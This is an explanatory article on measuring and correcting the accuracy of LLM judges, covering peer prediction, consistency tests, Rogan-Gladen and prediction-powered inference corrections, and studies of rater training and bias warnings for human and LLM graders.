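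Some evidence suggests that the models were applying a different standard. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Removing the question from the prompt improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. *TASTE* therefore shows that LLM judges don't yet predict these researchers' preferences well, but it can't show whose preferences would lead to better research.

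### Rewarding honest verdicts

Economists have studied the related problem of how to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check. Paying graders for agreeing with one another encourages them to guess the popular verdict, so a grader who spots an unusual fault in an essay would earn more by not mentioning it.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids this problem by rewarding graders for reports that help predict another grader's verdict. Suppose graders reject 20% of replies overall, but when one grader rejects a reply, a second rejects it half the time. If the first grader reports a rejection, the organizer raises the predicted chance that the second will too from 20% to 50%, then pays the first grader according to how accurate that prediction turns out to be. An honest report produces the best prediction, even though the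 second grader may well accept the reply. The method assumes that the organizer knows how the graders' verdicts are related and that the second grader is honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know this. Each person gives a verdict and predicts how many others will give each verdict. People score higher for accurate predictions and for verdicts that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of graders say that a reply recommends a dangerous dose. They expect 20% of the group to say so, while everyone else expects 5%. The geometric mean of these predictions, which Prelec's formula uses, is about 7.6%. Because 30% is higher than that, the "dangerous" verdict gets a positive score of ln(30/7.6) ≈ 1.4, even though most graders chose the other verdict.

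The method assumes a large group whose members start with the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who thinks the dose is dangerous should therefore expect more people to call it dangerous than someone who doesn't think so would expect.

Both methods reward honest judgments, even when those judgments are wrong. If all the graders sincerely believe that longer essays are better, they can say so and be paid. Graders can also succeed without being honest. If they all judge essays on length to save time, they can predict one another very well.

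### Judging the judges without human labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposes testing LLM judges without human labels. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order. The other is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all its preferences to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can fit all three preferences.

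Across 13 models, these measures correlated at about 0.8 with accuracy on the difficult part of LLMBar and at almost 0.9 with accuracy on RewardBench 2, both of which have known correct verdicts. So for ordinary LLMs, consistency is a useful clue to accuracy, probably because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, whether or not its verdicts are correct. Its choice never depends on the order of the answers, and ranking them by length never produces a contradiction. This becomes a practical risk if developers use the scores to improve their judges. Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its own rubric before comparing answers reduced order-related changes by 16%, but a judge that writes a bad rubric will also apply it consistently.

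Feng and colleagues also tested people, whose preferences changed with the order of the answers on about a third of the difficult pairs. They conclude that human verdicts may not be a reliable gold standard. But all the answers in the difficult set came from a single model and were often similar in quality, so many of these changes may be noise on close calls. Averaging over several people would reduce that noise.

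## How far can a few trusted labels correct the rest?

If every grader on a panel makes the same mistake, someone outside the panel has to catch it. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of a chatbot's 10,000 replies to patients is acceptable. An LLM judge can grade all of them, but doctors have time to check only 100. Statisticians have two main ways to correct the judge's overall pass rate using the doctors' trusted labels. Both can remove the bias in that rate, but one can add a lot of noise.

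### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable replies it rejects. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that accepts replies at random has a J of 0, whatever share it accepts.

Call the true pass rate θ, the sensitivity s and the specificity t. The judge accepts a share s of the good replies and a share 1 − t of the bad ones, so its raw pass rate p is

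$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-t) = \theta J + (1 - t)$$

Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\theta = \frac{p + t - 1}{J}$$

Suppose 60% of the replies are acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It accepts 54 of every 60 good replies and 12 of every 40 bad ones, so its raw pass rate is 0.66. J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60.

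The raw rate can also be too low. The same judge would give a chatbot with a true pass rate of 0.40 a raw rate of 0.54, and one with a true rate of 0.90 a raw rate of 0.84. The raw gap between them would be 0.30 instead of 0.50, because raw gaps are J times the true ones.

The correction applies only to the average. In every 100 replies, the judge still wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 6. The formula doesn't show which ones, so it doesn't help a patient who receives one of the 12 wrongly accepted replies.

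Dividing by J magnifies sampling error when J is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is 0.2, and a true pass rate of 0.60 gives an expected raw rate of 0.52. If the judge happens to accept 55% of a sample, the formula returns (0.55 + 0.6 − 1)/0.2 = 0.75, so an error of 0.03 in the raw rate becomes an error of 0.15 in the estimated pass rate.

An error of 0.03 is typical for a sample of about 280 replies, and the clinic can reduce it cheaply by having the judge grade more replies. But it also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the doctors' labels, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate substantially. If the clinic estimates this judge's sensitivity at 0.63 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

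### Prediction-powered inference

The other method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error directly. Suppose the doctors accept 60 of the 100 replies they grade, and the judge accepts 66 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is 0.06 too high on these replies, so the clinic subtracts 0.06 from the judge's pass rate on the rest.

In terms of sensitivity and specificity, the expected gap is the share of replies the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects:

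$$(1-\theta)(1-t) - \theta(1-s) = 0.12 - 0.06 = 0.06$$

This correction subtracts the expected gap from the raw rate and does not divide by J, so it does not enlarge an error in the raw rate. For the weaker judge, the expected gap is −0.08, so a raw rate of 0.55 instead of 0.52 gives an estimate of 0.63 instead of 0.60, and the error stays at 0.03.

A refined version called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the pass rate in the doctors' labels and adjusts it:

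$$\hat\theta = \text{doctors' rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on the doctors' sample})$$

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 excludes the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. With many judge verdicts, the best weight is θ(1 − θ)J/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.64 for the better judge and 0.19 for the weaker one. The weaker judge's weight would reduce the error of 0.03 to about 0.006. As J approaches 0, so does the weight, and the estimate approaches the one from the doctors' labels alone.

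### When removing bias increases the error

The table shows each method's root mean squared error when the true pass rate is 0.60, the doctors label 100 random replies and the judge grades an unlimited number. The errors are calculated from the large-sample formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Method | Judge with J = 0.6 | Judge with J = 0.2 |
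|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.062 | 0.245 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Doctors' labels alone | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The raw pass rate's error is all bias, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate's error is nearly all variance. Since mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, removing the bias helps only if it adds less variance than the bias squared. With 100 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has slightly more error than the raw rate if the judge is good, and three times as much if the judge is poor. More labels reduce the variance. With 400, the estimate for the good judge has an error of about 0.031, half that of the raw rate. For the poor judge, the estimate would need about 940 labels to match the raw rate's accuracy.

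Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner showing that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and people's votes on 10% of the comparisons served as trusted labels. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate closely matched chatbots.

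They also worked out when the correction is more precise than using the human labels alone. If half the answers are acceptable and a judge is equally good at recognizing acceptable and unacceptable ones, its sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 0.85. The requirement gets stricter as the share of acceptable answers moves away from half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

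Chen and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They then compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, again using 10% of the votes as trusted labels. The 90% intervals for Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the scale from 0 to 1, while those for PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

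But 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels per pair of chatbots, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' verdicts therefore seem to have added little or nothing. Both judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The raw win rates were worse, though, and in several cases their intervals never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits.

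### Borrowing labels from another chatbot

An important advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that an evaluator may be able to reuse old labels. Suppose the clinic's labels come from an older chatbot with a pass rate of 0.30. The judge with a J of 0.6 would have given that chatbot a raw rate of 0.48, which is 0.18 too high. Subtracting 0.18 from the new chatbot's raw rate of 0.66 gives 0.48, but the true rate is 0.60. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.60, because it takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old labels, and these can stay the same when the mix of good and bad replies changes. Lee and colleagues prefer the method for this reason.

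However, a judge's sensitivity can change from one chatbot to another. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Chatbot A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while chatbot B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and accepts every mistake it shares, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. The judge accepts 94% of A's correct answers but only 89% of B's, so its sensitivity is lower for the better chatbot.

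Fiedler tested borrowed labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Fiedler gave the judge, Mistral Large, each chatbot's reasoning without the final answer and had it judge whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this lead.

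| Method | Trusted labels | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | – | +0.048 | – |
| Raw verdicts | None | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | About 240 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each chatbot's own labels | About 480 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, each chatbot's own labels | About 240 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

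The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma looked worse even though it was better. Correcting both chatbots with Qwen's error rates widened this misleading gap. When both corrections use the same specificity, it cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, or −0.127/0.38 = −0.33. Because J is between 0 and 1 here, dividing by it enlarges the gap but can't change its sign. Fiedler shows that any method that borrows labels in this way has to divide by J. With borrowed labels, PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen.

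The judge's J may be low partly because the answer key covered only the final answers, while the judge was instructed to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If Gemma reached a right answer by poor reasoning, the judge could follow its instructions and still be counted wrong.

PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval just missed the true value. Using a second judge gave nearly the same overestimate (+0.137), so the error probably arose because the randomly chosen labeled questions happened to favor Gemma. PPI++ relies heavily on those questions when J is low.

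Fiedler recommends reporting J for each chatbot and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two chatbots were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the borrowed correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded a tie. Comparing J across chatbots also requires trusted labels for each one, which borrowing a correction was meant to make unnecessary.

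Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long responses, when the judge's accuracy varies between them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Using separate rates could correct for length bias in the average, but it leaves fewer trusted labels for estimating each rate.

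### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any unbiased method could gain from a judge's verdicts. If the evaluator picks the labeled outputs at random and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the number of labels is in effect multiplied by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. PPI++ with the best weight reaches this limit when judge verdicts are unlimited. For the clinic's better judge, ρ² is 0.385, so 100 labels are worth 163. For the weaker one, they are worth 104.

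Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and the judge grades 90 correctly. If its ten mistakes are all rejections of good answers, 100 labels with the judge are as informative as 180 without it. If it makes five mistakes of each kind, they are as informative as 125. If it accepts everything, it agrees with the labels 90% of the time but adds no information. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

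The theorem is less relevant to win rates because it compares the judge's accuracy with the chatbot's score. A chatbot that wins half its comparisons scores 0.5, and any useful judge is right more often than that. The formula still applies, so a judge that matches people on 85% of such comparisons, with errors equally common in both directions, makes 100 labels as useful as 196 would be alone. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4 nearly doubled the value of the labels for some chatbots but never reached a factor of two. On MMLU, gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

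The limit can be exceeded if judging is easier than doing the task, because the judge may then be more accurate than the model it grades. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle make the trusted labels worth up to four times as many. Having the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no always helped in Dorner and colleagues' test, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge graded a stronger model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its top choice, affects how much the model adds to human labels.

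A later analysis suggests that evaluators with few labels will often gain even less. Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that the evaluator knows the best weight for the judge's verdicts, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from the same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with an estimated weight and data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 20 labels, the correlation must be above 0.24. The clinic's weaker judge has a correlation of 0.20, so by this rule the clinic would need about 28 labels before that judge's verdicts helped at all, though the threshold is somewhat different for yes-or-no labels.

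This contradicts a claim in the original PPI++ paper that the method always improves on using the labels alone. Mani and colleagues point out that the claim holds only as the number of labels becomes large, whereas people use the method mainly because they have few. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too small. Evaluators can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate in advance how many labels a study needs. If the judge is uninformative, the study needs as many labels as it would without a judge.

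### When the trusted labels are wrong or contested

All these methods estimate what the people who supply the trusted labels would say. Suppose the clinic's doctors are lenient and accept 70 of 100 replies when only 60 deserve it. The correction then moves the judge's 66% up to 70%, further from the correct 60%. Having the judge grade more replies narrows the interval around the wrong number. Xu and colleagues' check on length corrections has the same weakness.

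One remedy is to check the labels themselves. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a correction in two stages. In a simplified version, the judge accepts 66% of all the clinic's replies. Nurses check 1,000 of them and accept 70%, compared with the judge's 66% on the same replies, so the estimate rises by 4 points. A senior panel then rechecks 200 of those and accepts 60%, compared with the nurses' 70%, so the estimate falls by 10 points, to 60%. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, the full method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the most trusted labels, when the ordinary labels were informative.

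If the panel reviews only the cases where the nurses disagree, it will miss the mistakes they share. Chew and Williams therefore require every reply the nurses check to have some known chance of reaching the panel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) similarly warns that adjusting a model's stated probabilities to match how often annotators agree can make those probabilities less accurate about the true labels.

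The panel may also be wrong. Chew and Williams define the right label for a subjective task as the one the panel's procedure would produce. They say that treating this label as an objective fact requires the further assumption that the procedure measures the right thing. Their definition is close to Hume's standard of qualified judges, and it is similarly difficult to choose the judges.

Contested labels cause a different problem, because sensitivity and specificity make sense only if each output has one right label. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. They suggest that where people systematically disagree, the target may need to be the spread of their judgments.

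In the earlier example, most raters voted "not toxic" on the sarcastic comment, but the website's policy was to hide it. If an evaluator uses the majority vote as the trusted label, an LLM judge that answers "toxic" is counted as wrong, and the correction moves the estimated share of comments to hide in the wrong direction. The website could instead collect response sets from a few raters and use them to decide whether each comment should be hidden, and the same formulas would then estimate the right share.

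## Does trying to avoid bias make verdicts more accurate?

Correcting a pass rate after grading doesn't change any individual verdict. An organization that wants better verdicts has to change how its graders work, and the obvious way is to warn them about common biases. Industrial psychologists tested such warnings on people in the 1950s, mainly for staff appraisals, and researchers now run similar experiments on LLM judges. The warnings changed people's ratings but did little to make them more accurate. LLM judges seem to benefit more, but this is partly because of how the tests work.

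### Halo and leniency

An appraisal form usually asks for separate scores on several qualities, such as how well a manager builds rapport and how well she resolves conflict. Psychologists worried about two patterns in these scores. Halo is a tendency to give one person similar scores on every quality, as if they were all based on a general impression. Leniency is a tendency to give everyone favorable scores. Both are easy to measure from the ratings alone, because halo produces a small spread across qualities and leniency produces a high average.

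One of the two main ways to train raters is rater error training, in which a trainer explains halo, leniency and similar errors and tells raters to avoid them. Some versions were short lectures. Latham, Wexley and Pursell introduced a longer workshop in 1975, in which trainees rated videotaped performances and discussed the errors in one another's scores.

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches a shared standard. The trainer defines each quality and describes what someone who deserves a 7 does differently from someone who deserves a 2. Trainees then practice on examples and learn which scores were right and why.

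The designers of error training assumed that ratings with less halo and leniency would be more accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three published studies had tested this before 1981.

### Where the "true scores" came from

Checking whether avoiding bias makes verdicts more accurate requires correct scores to compare the ratings with. Much of this research took those scores from *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977), a study for which Borman videotaped actors performing two jobs. For one job, eight scenes of five to nine minutes each showed a manager talking with a problem employee. The scripts followed score profiles chosen in advance. One manager, for example, was meant to deserve a 6 for structuring the interview but a 3.5 for developing the employee.

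Fourteen experts, half of them psychology graduate students and half practicing industrial psychologists, studied the scripts and then rated the performances. They agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, and their average scores matched the intended ones well. Borman used those averages as the true scores.

In ISO's terms this is a consensus value, so any mistake all the experts made is part of the "truth". But the experts, unlike the raters, had read the scripts, and the scenes were written to show particular strengths and weaknesses. Few evaluators of essays or chatbots have such a good reference.

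### What the training changed

Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 123 college students rate videotaped performances, some after error training and some without it. The training reduced halo, though more for one job than the other, but didn't improve accuracy. Stamoulis reports that Bernardin and Pence's (1980) error training also failed to improve accuracy and in some cases lowered it.

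In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 students to error training, training in a shared standard, a mixture of the two, or no training. Each program lasted 90 minutes and used two of Borman's tapes for practice. The students then rated the other six managers on five qualities, from 1 to 7.

| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Excess halo | Leniency |
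|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Warnings about errors | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.05 | +0.38 |
| Shared standard | 0.92 | 0.84 | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

The correlations are converted from the transformed averages that Pulakos reports. Excess halo is how far the correlations between a rater's scores on different qualities exceeded the true correlations, on a similar transformed scale. Leniency is how far the average score exceeded the true average.

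Warnings removed nearly all the excess halo, but the students' scores were not significantly closer to the true ones. The warned students did rank the managers more accurately on each quality, so Pulakos's summary that error training had no effect on accuracy is a little too harsh. Students who learned the shared standard kept most of their halo but were the most accurate group. They also stopped scoring too leniently, a problem the warnings had targeted but did not reduce.

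The program that combined warnings with the shared standard produced a worse correlation than the standard alone. Several students said they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to rate some managers more uniformly. Another reason may be that the combined program covered twice as much material in the same 90 minutes.

The comparison favors the shared standard because students in that group practiced with feedback on how close they came to the experts' scores, and the same experts' scores then defined accuracy. The result shows that people can learn a panel's standard in an hour and a half, which is useful if the panel is right. If the panel overrated managers who talk confidently, the training would teach students to overrate them too.

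The standard also has to fit the task. In a follow-up with 144 students, *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) used two forms, one asking how effective a manager was and the other how often the manager did certain things. Teaching students what effective behavior looks like produced the most accurate ratings on the first form. On the second, only practice in spotting and counting the behaviors made ratings more accurate.

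Stamoulis again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. He had expected it to help mainly raters with unusual standards, but his data didn't show this. Two later meta-analyses, by Woehr and Huffcutt in 1994 and by Roch and colleagues in 2012, also concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate.

### Why less halo doesn't mean more accuracy

Murphy and Balzer's *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) found almost no relationship between how much halo and leniency raters showed and how accurate they were. Across 10 studies with 1,096 raters, the average correlation between error measures and accuracy was 0.05, so one accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in the other. Murphy and Balzer looked for conditions under which the relationship was stronger and found none. They advised against using error measures as indirect signs of accuracy.

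Halo, the tendency to give someone similar scores on every quality, can be accurate. Some managers are good at nearly everything, and a writer who thinks clearly tends to produce both better arguments and better sentences. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argues that the usual measures mix this true halo with the illusory kind, and proposes that applied researchers stop using them as outcomes. Measures of leniency have the same problem, since a high average may mean that the class wrote good essays.

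Pulakos's experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. She knew the true correlations, so she could tell how much of the halo was excessive, and removing the excess still helped only a little. A rater can spread scores by the right amount but give the high and low scores to the wrong qualities. Suppose a manager deserves 7, 6 and 4 on three qualities. A rater who gives 6, 6 and 6 shows complete halo and is off by one point on average. A rater who was taught to spread out scores and gives 4, 6 and 7 has exactly the right spread but is off by two points on average.

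Halo can even reduce error. Suppose an essay deserves 6.5 for its argument and 5.5 for its clarity, and a rater's impression of each is unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Scoring the two separately gives a mean squared error of 1.5² = 2.25. If the rater averages the two impressions and gives the result as both scores, each score has a bias of half a point, but the variance falls to 2.25/2 = 1.125 if the noise is independent. The mean squared error is then 0.25 + 1.125 = 1.375, so the scores are more accurate even though they are biased. This may be why an earlier review by Cooper, which Pulakos cites, found that ratings with more halo were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

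### Warning an LLM judge

An LLM judge's prompt can include a short warning about bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models, with 500 items for each of seven biases. One warning told the judge that academic-sounding citations don't make an answer more correct. They also tested self-review, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of a named bias, and then decides again.

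The table shows average scores across the three judges. Each score is the share of correct verdicts, except for position, where it is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias toward | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and other signs of authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
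| Positive tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| First position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-review raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings raised it in 13, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in one, so they were less dependable than the researchers' phrase "consistent improvements" suggests. No drop was larger than 2 percentage points.

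Warnings worked best against authority bias. In one example, the correct answer says that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, and the wrong answer cites an invented 2021 paper to claim that the phone dies. Claude chose the wrong answer on 106 such items under the plain prompt. A warning corrected 62 of these mistakes and self-review only 28. When reviewing its verdict, Claude often recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false. But it checked whether it had been biased when it should have checked whether the answer was wrong, and it decided that it wasn't biased because it had picked the answer for its relevance.

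These gains are less impressive than they look because, in the authority, confidence and formatting items, the researchers always attached the attractive feature to the wrong answer and made the right one plainer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would therefore get a perfect score on the authority items, but it would do badly on real answers, where citations are often genuine. Items with the citation on the right answer would show whether the warnings cause this overcorrection.

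Some of the improvement from self-review may come from the extra reasoning it involves. The plain prompt told the judges not to explain their choice, while the review asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking the judges to review their choices without mentioning bias would have been a useful control. Naming the bias does seem to matter, though, at least for length. When Claude checked for "any systematic bias", its score on length rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the review named length.

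### Nine strategies and five judges

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight ways of reducing bias, on models that are now fairly old. One had the judge score each answer against a general rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Another had it reason step by step. A third showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and the software recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. A combined strategy used all three.

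The first outcome was the judges' agreement with people's preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The table also shows the judges' length bias on Soumik's padded pairs. A positive number means the judge prefers the longer version.

| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined strategy | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
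| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Only the gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are clearly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The four judges whose agreement rose at all also showed a stronger preference for longer answers. One measure improved while the other worsened, much as happened with Pulakos's students. The individual changes in bias are uncertain because there were only 50 padded pairs.

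A rubric that rewards completeness and depth might push a judge toward longer answers. The rubric can't be the only cause, though, because step-by-step reasoning without one moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. The judges may also have agreed more with people because people like longer answers too. A judge can agree more with human preferences without becoming more accurate if it picks up the bias of the people it is compared with.

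Soumik's second set of results, on 200 items from LLMBar, comes closer to testing accuracy because one answer in each pair is clearly better.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
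| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined strategy gave Llama its best result on MT-Bench and its worst on LLMBar. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's score, and Soumik concludes that doing so discards correct verdicts.

Recording a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the outputs discards some right verdicts, but it discards about as many wrong ones. One of the judge's two verdicts on such a pair is right, so a single reading gets about half of these pairs right by luck. Recording a tie gets none of them right on LLMBar, where ties are always wrong. GPT-4o's drop of 11 points is what we would expect if its verdict changed on about 22% of pairs. The judge is no worse at comparing outputs than before, but its guesses are now recorded as ties.

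On MT-Bench, declaring a tie often helped, because people had called 24% of those comparisons ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie 4% of the time under the plain prompt and 16% under the combined strategy, so part of its gain probably comes from declaring more ties. Claude's gain must have another source, since it declared half as many ties under the combined strategy as under the plain prompt.

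Step-by-step reasoning, which isn't aimed at any particular bias, was the safest choice on LLMBar. It improved the accuracy of four judges, including a 13-point gain for Claude, and made no difference to the fifth.

### Giving the judge a standard

A rubric is the closest equivalent of frame-of-reference training for an LLM judge, but Soumik's rubric did little by itself. It changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1 and +2.2 points and lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. A list of qualities such as clarity and relevance doesn't specify what a good answer to a particular question contains. Pulakos's students got much more specific training, with examples of each score and feedback on their practice.

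More specific rubrics seem to do better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of using rubrics with LLM judges on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of harmful responses. Giving the judge one rubric and asking for one score worked best. It reduced the average gap from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges, and in several cases matched or beat human raters who weren't experts. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria and having software rewrite the prompt both did worse. All five methods used a rubric, so the study doesn't show how much a rubric adds.

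*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Ten models rated sentences for toxicity and sentiment, and their ratings were compared with people's ratings of the same sentences. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to a detailed guide with a description of each score and worked examples. For toxicity, the detailed guide raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 (Krippendorff's alpha) and cut their average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, it made no difference.

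Toxicity is the vaguer of the two ideas and people agreed less about it, so there was more for a guide to clarify. Much of the gain came on one awkward scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges using it overestimated how toxic sentences were, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral". The guide explained what the numbers meant.

In a second task, the same models were given the correct answers to very hard questions and judged whether 600 responses were right. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. More detailed prompts hardly changed this accuracy, but they did change the kinds of mistakes the models made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the mistakes under the bare prompt and 52% under the detailed prompt.

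Suppose a judge makes 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. Under the bare prompt, about 17 would be wrong answers it accepted and 4 would be right answers it rejected, so the chatbot's total would be about 13 too high. Under the detailed prompt, the split would be about 11 to 10, so the total would be only about 1 too high. The detailed prompt therefore helps someone who wants the chatbot's overall score, but not someone who relies on the individual verdicts, because 21 of them are still wrong.

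For most items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct when nearly all the judges themselves agreed on it, so mistakes that nearly all of them made would not show up in these figures.

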